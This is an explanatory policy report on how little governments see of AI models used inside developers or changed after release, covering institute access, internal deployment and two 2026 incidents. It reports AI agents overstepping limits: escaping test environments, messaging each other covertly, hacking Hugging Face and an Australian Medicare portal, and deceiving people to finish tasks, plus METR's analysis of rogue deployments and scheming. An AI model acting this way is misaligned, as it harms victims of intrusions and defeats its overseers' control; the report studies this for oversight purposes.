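# What governments cannot see of AI systems used inside developers or changed after release

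## What do government AI institutes see, and where does their view stop?

A government AI institute is a public technical body that tests advanced AI models and tells ministers and agencies what those models can do. Britain set up the first in 2023, and the United States, the European Union and Australia followed. The institutes mostly study models from the few developers that train the most capable general-purpose systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

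An institute gets access to a model when the developer grants it, usually in the weeks before release (when people outside the company can first use the model). It does not normally observe the model's development, and a good deal happens both before and after those weeks.

### The main institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the longest record of the government AI institutes. Leading developers have let it test their models before release, always voluntarily. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

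Its American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) calls the center the administration's main body for evaluating and testing models.

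The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is different because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Act has let the Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute only in November 2025. No leading developer has its headquarters there, so the institute depends on foreign companies, or on what other institutes choose to share, to learn about systems not yet on the market.

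### One model, from training to copies

To see the limits of this access, suppose a developer spends the autumn training a model named Heron. Training is an automated search for a very large set of numbers, called weights, that make the model good at its work. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter it. At this stage the developer's staff know what they are building. Suppliers of chips and computing time may know that a very large calculation is running, but not what it will produce.

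In January, Heron becomes useful enough that the developer's engineers start using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Some models are never released and are only used this way. The developer keeps the records of Heron's work on its own servers, and a government learns of them if the developer tells it.

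In May the developer gives government testers access to Heron. They test it with sets of questions and simulated attacks and write up what they find. Their results describe one version of the model, in that month, with whatever tools the testers gave it.

In June the developer releases Heron, either as a hosted service, which keeps the weights on the developer's machines, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Some people then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Others leave the weights alone and build scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, a memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. Suppose that in May Heron failed a long hacking exercise because it kept losing track of its progress. By September a customer has it writing notes to itself and retrying each failed step,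 and Heron finishes the exercise with the same weights. The May result was correct for the system the testers had, but it is now a poor guide to the system in use.

Copying is the last stage. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, Heron runs on machines the developer doesn't know about. Whoever has a copy can fine-tune it, and the developer gets no record of what they do.

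| Stage of Heron's life | Who holds the information | What reaches the state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (autumn) | The developer; suppliers know roughly how much computing it uses | Public announcements, and notices where a law requires them | Gap 1, internal use, opens here |
| Internal deployment (from January) | The developer alone, so far as its own monitoring works | What the developer volunteers; reports of incidents, after the fact | **Gap 1: internal use** |
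| Government testing (May) | The developer and the testers | Test results for one version and one set-up | None for the abilities tested |
| Release (June) | The developer, which can log what happens on its hosted service | What any customer can see, plus what the developer reports | Use is visible mainly to the developer |
| Modification (from June) | The developer for changes it makes or hosts; customers for their own scaffolding | Little, unless someone tests the model again | **Gap 2: changes after release** |
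| Copying (once the weights are out) | Each holder of a copy, separately | What holders publish, and what victims or researchers notice | **Gap 3: published or stolen weights** |

"The developer alone" in the second row may overstate what the developer can see. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House that hundreds, and possibly tens of thousands, of cases of AI models getting out of their test environments may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff detecting them. In Johnson's reporting that month, Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests models for developers, explains that companies run so many AI agents, at such speed, that humans cannot keep up with supervising them. Painter told Congress that "monitoring of AI is now in large part done by other AI systems". A government that obtained everything a developer knew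 about its internal models would still miss whatever the developer had failed to detect.

### How much access governments had in late 2026

The American arrangements rest on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, gives the fullest public account of the order's testing provisions in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The order tells several departments to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the tests, and its director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", a group of favoured early users for which no published criteria exist.

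The 30 days are counted back from a release, even if only a limited one. On Heron's timetable, the government would get involved after about four months of internal use, and a model that its developer never meant to release would have no date to count back from. The tests also cover only hacking, so a developer could finish the process without anyone in government having looked at biology, for example.

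The White House completed the framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that it invites developers to take part but cannot compel them. Hardly anyone outside the process has read it. In August, Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details remained confidential. CBS News found on September 10 that the text was still unreleased, and by the middle of October the administration had not published the testing agreement it said it had reached with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. So the framework might contain terms on models in internal use, but everything officials have described publicly concerns models that are about to be released.

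FAS thinks some developers might decline to take part, since they cannot inspect classified tests or check that the NSA applies them evenly across companies, and the benefits may not justify the time. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, gives some support for this, reporting that in June Meta had yet to sign up when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review. But the larger developers have mostly cooperated so far, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. Outright refusal looks like a smaller problem than governments not asking about internal use, which can go on for months at a developer that cooperates with every request.

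Two newer American measures come closer to oversight inside the companies. On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a voluntary White House Accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduces for general readers. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its terms include internal controls, an independent external auditor to judge whether they work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. Such an auditor might well see internal deployment, but the reports go to the board. Trump spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but more than a month later the administration had not explained how it would check on the companies.

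On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the White House's AI task force announced that companies must report such incidents immediately. The task force called this "not optional", though its statement left penalties and enforcement unclear (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Unlike pre-release testing, a duty to report incidents covers internal models, but it informs the government only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed.

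CAISSI, the civilian centre that is supposed to do much of the testing, is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. FAS estimates that having outside research centres check models against the classified hacking tests would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, which is three to seven and a half times CAISSI's whole annual budget. The centre has also lacked a permanent head for months. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later.

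CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The US government may still see as much as before, but Congress, other governments and outside researchers now see less of what it sees, and nobody can check the centre's work. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it influence and money, which is a plausible argument given its budget of $10 million a year.

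Britain's better-funded institute learned in September that its funding did not guarantee access to new models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied already, since it had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 and said access was at first limited to US organisations. An American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems slightly at odds with the British institute's statement that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, unless American agencies had finished testing that model first.

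By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, and American developers could again share models with the British before release, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies had not commented when the story ran. If the story is right, a foreign government's request cut off part of what UK AISI could see until it was withdrawn. Voluntary access leaves an institute exposed to such requests in a way that a legal right of entry would not.

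By the autumn, proposals to let governments see more were circulating. Cantwell and Rounds want CAISSI to write standards that would also cover the security of the environments where AI systems are "used internally". *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

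### Three kinds of ignorance

People who complain that governments "can't see" what AI developers are doing may mean any of three problems, and a measure that fixes one may not fix the others.

A government may not know that a system exists. This is normal for a model in its first weeks of internal use, and for most privately altered copies of an open-weight model. For a developer's own model, a short notice would fix this, but officials would learn only the model's name and perhaps its size from the notice alone.

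A government may also know that a system exists without knowing what it can do. UK AISI was in this position with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced the model and some American organisations were already using it, but the institute's testers had not used it. Testing can show what a system can do, but only for the version, scaffolding and dangers that the testers chose. It can also fail outright. FAS warns that a dangerous model could pass the American tests without the NSA designating it, and because the tests are classified, no outside expert could catch the mistake.

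Finally, a government may know a system and its abilities well without knowing how it is used, including what it does unprompted. The US State Department learned only in October 2026, from Anthropic, that one of the company's test models had filed visa applications on the department's website in May and August. No capability test would have revealed this, because almost any recent model can fill in a form. To find out, a government needs the logs or a report from someone inside the company who reads them.

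Officials have to discover a model before they can test it, but its use can come to light before they do either. A company that suffers a break-in may find traces of an AI agent in its network before anyone can identify the model, and the model's developer may learn of the attack from the victim.

The three gaps in Heron's life cycle involve different kinds of ignorance. Internal use can involve all three kinds, although one company holds most of the answers and a government could in principle ask it. When someone modifies a hosted model after release, everyone knows the model exists, but the test results are out of date and the developer holds the record of use. When the weights are published, everyone knows about the original model and can test it, but governments do not know about the altered versions or what people do with them, and no single company could tell them.

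## How do models used only inside developers differ from the ones the public gets?

Engineers at Heron's developer had been working with it for five months by the time customers got it in June. Their version may well have differed from the public one, because a developer can run the same weights with more or fewer restrictions and connect them to whatever it likes.

### What developers use their own models for

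Developers use internal models mostly to help build other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the main jobs as AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and looking after the company's core infrastructure. In coding, an engineer describes a change, and the model writes and tests it. In an experiment, the model may write the training script, launch a small training run, read the results and choose what to try next. To produce training data, a model writes examples or grades another model's answers. Its successor learns from them, so a flaw in the older model can pass into the newer one. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself.

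Some of these tools never leave the company. Google has had a coding assistant for its own engineers, trained on the company's private data. But developers also give sensitive internal work to models that anyone can buy, and Charnock and colleagues argue that a definition of internal deployment limited to internal-only models would miss this. They would define it by the task instead. This seems right to me if the concern is risk, though perhaps not secrecy, because a released model that can edit the code used to train its successor can do more harm than an unreleased one that answers staff questions about holiday pay.

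The share of code that AI writes gives a rough idea of how much developers use it internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production software as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) put Google's share of new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said engineers still approve what the models write. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier given a higher figure for his company, about 90%, so the two Anthropic figures presumably count different things.

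The percentage of code a model writes is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes, since a model could write four lines in five while a person made every decision. Two other Anthropic figures are more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September 2026, the company also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If "leads" means what it appears to mean, models at Anthropic had begun to direct some of the research as well as carry it out.

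### Fewer safeguards, wider access, higher stakes

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare internal and public systems and find three main differences.

Internal models often have fewer safeguards. Before release, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and usage rules. Its employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request. Developers accept this because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, and because refusals hinder research. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, which gives staff another reason to want them loosened.

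It is hard to say how common such versions are in everyday work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) treated the whole question as partly speculative for lack of outside evidence in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the research group Apollo Research. Anthropic has since documented helpful-only versions of a model in its own tests, including a controlled trial of how much the model helps people with virology. This confirms that the versions exist and that some staff use them, but it doesn't show that every engineer has access to one.

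The second difference is that employees have more access to the model, and the model has more access to the company. A customer uses a public model through an interface that limits and logs what they do, while an employee with the right permissions can change the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. A public chatbot normally cannot access the developer's own servers, but an internal model may read private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, with little human involvement.

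Finally, the tasks matter more. A mistake in training code can do more damage than one in a customer's spreadsheet, because it can affect every later model and everyone who uses one. Kwon and Casper also include internal uses unrelated to building AI, such as analysing the private behaviour of a platform's users to keep them engaged, or planning business strategy from confidential information.

Because of these differences, a government may not learn much about the internal version by testing the public one, even when both run on identical weights. The public Heron might refuse when testers ask it to attack a network in May, while the helpful-only Heron used inside the developer might comply.

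### Why outsiders hear about released models

Releasing a model produces information about it whether or not the developer cooperates. Within days of Heron's launch, customers complain about its failures, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about it and rival companies look for weaknesses. An official could learn a fair amount by reading the news and subscribing to Heron.

In January none of those people had Heron. Its only users were employees, who owe the company confidentiality, and it had no launch date for outsiders to notice. A company can retrain and reconnect an internal model from week to week, without the fixed versions that customers expect. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment produces no signals outside the company, and that information gets out only when the company discloses it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work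 on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

Outsiders get some signals about internal models, so "no signals" is a slight exaggeration. Employees gossip and sometimes leak information, companies boast about results, and an internal model can do something that outsiders notice. But a regulator can't plan around gossip, and the boasts are about successes. The dull facts an official would most want, such as which systems a model can edit and how often it ignores instructions, don't normally reach anyone outside the company.

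### Risks that begin before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI differs from ordinary products because possessing a model or using it internally can endanger people outside the company. Most safety testing takes place before release because that timing makes sense for ordinary products such as cars, which don't endanger the public until they leave the factory.

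One danger is that someone steals the weights and uses them without the developer's safeguards. A test scheduled for the month before release does not prevent this. METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company worried about what a model is doing can switch it off, but the weights still exist and still need guarding.

How much internal deployment adds to this danger is debatable. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one whose weights the developer keeps, and possibly harder. But a rival state that wanted to reach the front of the field, rather than follow a few months behind, would need the newest internal model, as Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They also describe two security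 failures. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They don't report that weights were stolen in either case.

The second danger METR describes is misuse by insiders. A few employees may have private access to a system that can plan a cyberattack and that refuses fewer requests than any customer's version would. The third is a model that pursues goals nobody intended. It might sabotage research, try to copy its own weights out of the company, or persuade people to help it. This could happen during training or internal use, before any release test.

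Stix and colleagues examine two paths other than theft and insider misuse. In the first, a model "schemes", meaning that it hides aims that differ from its developer's. The company doesn't know this and uses the model for AI research, where it needs computing power, access to code and some say over how the company trains the next model. It can then pass its aims on to a successor that has still more access, while each step looks to the company like a sensible use of the model.

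The second path is possible even if models behave as intended. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company with hundreds of human researchers could have the equivalent of tens of millions. Its progress would speed up enormously, while the public would see only the occasional product. Stix and colleagues fear that a small group could gain great economic and political power this way before democratic institutions knew it was happening.

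In early 2025 these were arguments about the future, and Stix and colleagues admitted that public evidence was thin. The claim about acceleration has since gained considerable support. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. He was in a position to know, and he was arguing for slower progress, which would put his own company at some disadvantage.

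### How long do developers keep models to themselves?

There are few well-dated cases. Most of those below come from Stix and colleagues and from Delaney and colleagues. The case of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, comes from Buck's 2026 post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Model | First known inside the developer | First available outside | Delay |
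|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, speech) | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 at the latest, as "Q*" | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | At least 3 weeks before release | August 2025 | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |

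The dates don't all measure the same thing. "Q*" was the name of an early form of the work that led to o1, so staff may have had something like the finished model for less than ten months. The three weeks for GPT-5 are how long METR had to test it, and OpenAI's own staff surely had it for longer. The last date is that of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the announcement, and the general public did not get the model that day. The 2026 update of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds three later models that staff seem to have used before the public could, GPT-5.5 at OpenAI and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at Anthropic, but gives no durations for them.

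Still, delays before release seem to have shortened, from six months or more in 2022–24 to about one or two months by early 2026, probably because of competition. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 because no other developer had a model as good, and Buck doubts that it could do so again. There have been exceptions. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the leading international mathematics competition for school students, and Delaney and Acharya reported in late August that its release was still months away.

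The gap in ability between internal and public models depends on the length of the delay before release and the rate of progress. Delaney and Acharya cite METR's 2025 estimate that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model six months ahead could complete tasks about 80% longer, and a model six weeks ahead could complete tasks about 15% longer, which is a small gap. These figures are rough, because ability can jump between models and developers keep improving a model during the internal period.

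Buck reaches a similarly modest conclusion by a different method, estimating that access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median estimate. Their extra knowledge is mostly about how companies train models to behave and how they handle problems, and less often about what new models can do. Buck's estimate is probably the best argument that the gap was small in early 2026. But Buck talks regularly to researchers at the companies and hears a good deal of gossip, so a civil servant in Canberra would be further behind.

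### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, an outside organisation, assessed AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It published the results on May 19 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time. METR could read their raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers or acts. The companies also supplied unpublished information about the models' capabilities, the pace of progress, and how staff used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the findings of a researcher who had worked inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The exercise assessed companies rather than particular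 models, so METR could repeat it without waiting for a release.

METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

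METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. They could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks when success was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a rogue deployment would need most.

The evidence on motive is harder to interpret. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Apparently they did so just to get through the task, and METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company that relies on agents to run its safety tests should worry about cheating of any kind.

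The companies could not veto the public report, a change METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding. The four that remained could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR marked a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the report lost some interesting supporting detail but, except where noted, nothing important to those conclusions.

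METR acknowledges that it was under pressure because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on ability or safety, though a government deciding which developer to inspect first would want those comparisons.

I'd still give this report more weight than any other public evidence about internal models in early 2026, because METR used the models and saw the private information. Its main weakness now is its age. It was published nine weeks after the window ended, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

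### Did the gap stay small?

Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, November 24, 2026). Some people at the companies wanted to keep future top models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

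The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test scores or dates of first internal use, so we can't add a row to the table. But there is public evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders know about these abilities because the companies chose to show them, but companies don't want to show most of what a government would worry about.

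There are reasons to expect the gap to grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, notes that when progress speeds up, the same delay leaves public models further behind internal ones. If the doubling time in the earlier calculation fell from seven months to three and a half, a model six weeks ahead could handle tasks about 30% longer, instead of 15%. Patel also expects the delays to lengthen, because release takes work that doesn't speed up research, such as building filters, preparing products and dealing with lawyers, and each new model may provoke a public or political backlash. A company that believes it is close to far more powerful AI also has less to gain from selling its current version.

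In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One suggested that companies would sell smaller models trained to imitate the internal one, in which case the public would get a new product every few months without getting access to the internal model itself.

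Caution can also lengthen the time a model is used only internally. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases may protect the public from misuse, but unless the company also limits its own use of the model, they extend the time in which only the developer can see what the model does. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

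Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. He argues that safeguards too weak for ordinary users are certainly too weak for a model that is building the next one. I think this is true of some safeguards but not others. Monitors that miss a model's misbehaviour in public use would also miss it in internal use. But a developer must also stop millions of strangers from persuading a public model to help with a biological weapon, and it could fail at that while keeping good control of what the model does for a few hundred vetted engineers.

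## When internal models caused incidents in 2026, when did governments find out?

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are documented well enough to work out who knew what and when, often to the day. In June an internal AI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the Australian government. In July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told no government about either intrusion until it was over, mainly because the company had not noticed it.

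### Hugging Face

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. In many of the training runs, the agents were not allowed to contact one another or use the internet. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared server, and saw agents using the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company should have responded sooner to some early signs.

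The next sign came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged activity on the research network, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test that was still running, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, another alert went off after the agents' traffic had knocked out the shared server. This time security staff took the server offline and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. The next day OpenAI reported a flaw in the server software to its maker, and on July 7 the tests resumed. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realize that the agents had built a message board, although another team had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier.

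By July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions from July 9 to July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that only a few OpenAI staff used. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, put its share at 95%. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. UK AISI had tested Sol's hacking ability, and OpenAI (2026) cited those tests when it announced the incident, but the internal model had no release date to prompt such a test.

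Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's staff to search their research network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials that their agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible.

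Officials first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, whose July 16 notice said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Accounts differ on which agency this was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says it was local police, while sources quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) say the FBI knew before OpenAI had noticed anything. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in the original Reuters story but did not say what they were, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. On either account, law enforcement knew of the attack before OpenAI discovered its role, which OpenAI's own report dates to four days after Hugging Face's notice. During those four days, the authorities had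 a report of a crime by an AI agent but did not know who owned the agent.

OpenAI seems to have told the European Union within about a day of finding out. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a European Commission official as saying on July 31 that each company had told the Commission about its incidents before the public heard. On July 20 OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission on one of those two days.

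The date the US government found out is less clear. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, could not establish on July 23 whether OpenAI had notified the White House or the federal cyber agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. That same day, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) does not report when he was briefed or by whom. The only certainty is that the White House knew by July 23, two days after the news became public. There seems to be no public date for when the US government's AI testing centre or UK AISI learned of the attack.

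American states had to ask OpenAI for information. Fifteen told the company to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is better documented on the government's side. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned them into a timeline.

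OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (still June 18 in the United States), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia.

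Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, the company reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, and by August 12 its security team had documented the intrusion.

Four weeks later, at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes a five-paragraph message. Staff first looked at it on Friday afternoon and began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday, September 15, they confirmed the flaw and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

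The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, around September 19. The email had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that he was unhappy about the wait.

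The government might have learned of the intrusion earlier in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, who was then acting prime minister. Marles says Altman did not mention it. OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion since mid-August at the latest, but Altman may not have known.

OpenAI and the Australian government describe the agent's actions differently. OpenAI said publicly that its model had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese called it a hack and said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated this as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not support. But an email OpenAI sent to Services Australia two weeks earlier partly supports Albanese's account. The company wrote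 that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back "a small test file on the server".

The two sides still dispute how much the agent wrote and how serious it is to break into a service meant to give statistics to anyone who asks. Both say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

### Where the time went

The table starts the clock for Hugging Face on July 11, when the agents entered its production systems, and uses Australian dates for Medicare.

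| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Where the delay arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection by OpenAI | July 11 to July 20: 9 days | June 19 to August 12: up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| Detection to OpenAI's first known notice to a government | July 20 to July 21 at the latest: 1 day or less (EU) | August 12 to September 10: at least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Notice to an official opening it | Not public | September 10 to September 11: 1.5 days | Government |
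| Notice to decision-makers | White House knew by July 23, at most 3 days after OpenAI's discovery | September 10 to about September 19: 9 days, including the 1.5 above | Government, so far as the dates show |
| Event to decision-makers | At most 12 days | About 92 days | |

OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the intrusion, measured in a single time zone. Press reports counted 84 days because they used the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the email.

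Those 83 days make up about 90% of the Australian delay. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion because its monitoring had missed it. For at least 29 more days, it knew but did not tell the victim. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

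In July, OpenAI had published preliminary findings on the Hugging Face attack a day after it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Nobody in Australia was asking about the Medicare case, which OpenAI's staff recorded two weeks before the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on August 26. OpenAI told Services Australia about the case two weeks after that report.

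The delay on the government's side was much shorter, and some of it had ordinary causes. The email went unopened for a day and a half, and a weekend followed. It was also reasonable to check that the flaw was real before alarming the prime minister. The four days between the notice to the Signals Directorate and the notice to the prime minister's office and the AI institute are harder to explain. Had OpenAI written directly to the directorate or the institute, most of the nine days might have been saved, but the institute would still have learned of the agent almost three months after the event.

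Services Australia could in principle have caught the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did, so the first 54 days are not purely OpenAI's failure. But Hugging Face is a technology company that used its own AI agents in its defence, and most public agencies are not so well equipped.

The table gives nine days to detection for the Hugging Face incident, but counting from late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents misbehaving, the company took about eight weeks to tell anyone in government. Some people at OpenAI knew part of what was happening throughout that time. The information did not reach colleagues who could have connected it with the later alerts. Similarly, the people in Canberra who received OpenAI's email were not the ones who most needed it.

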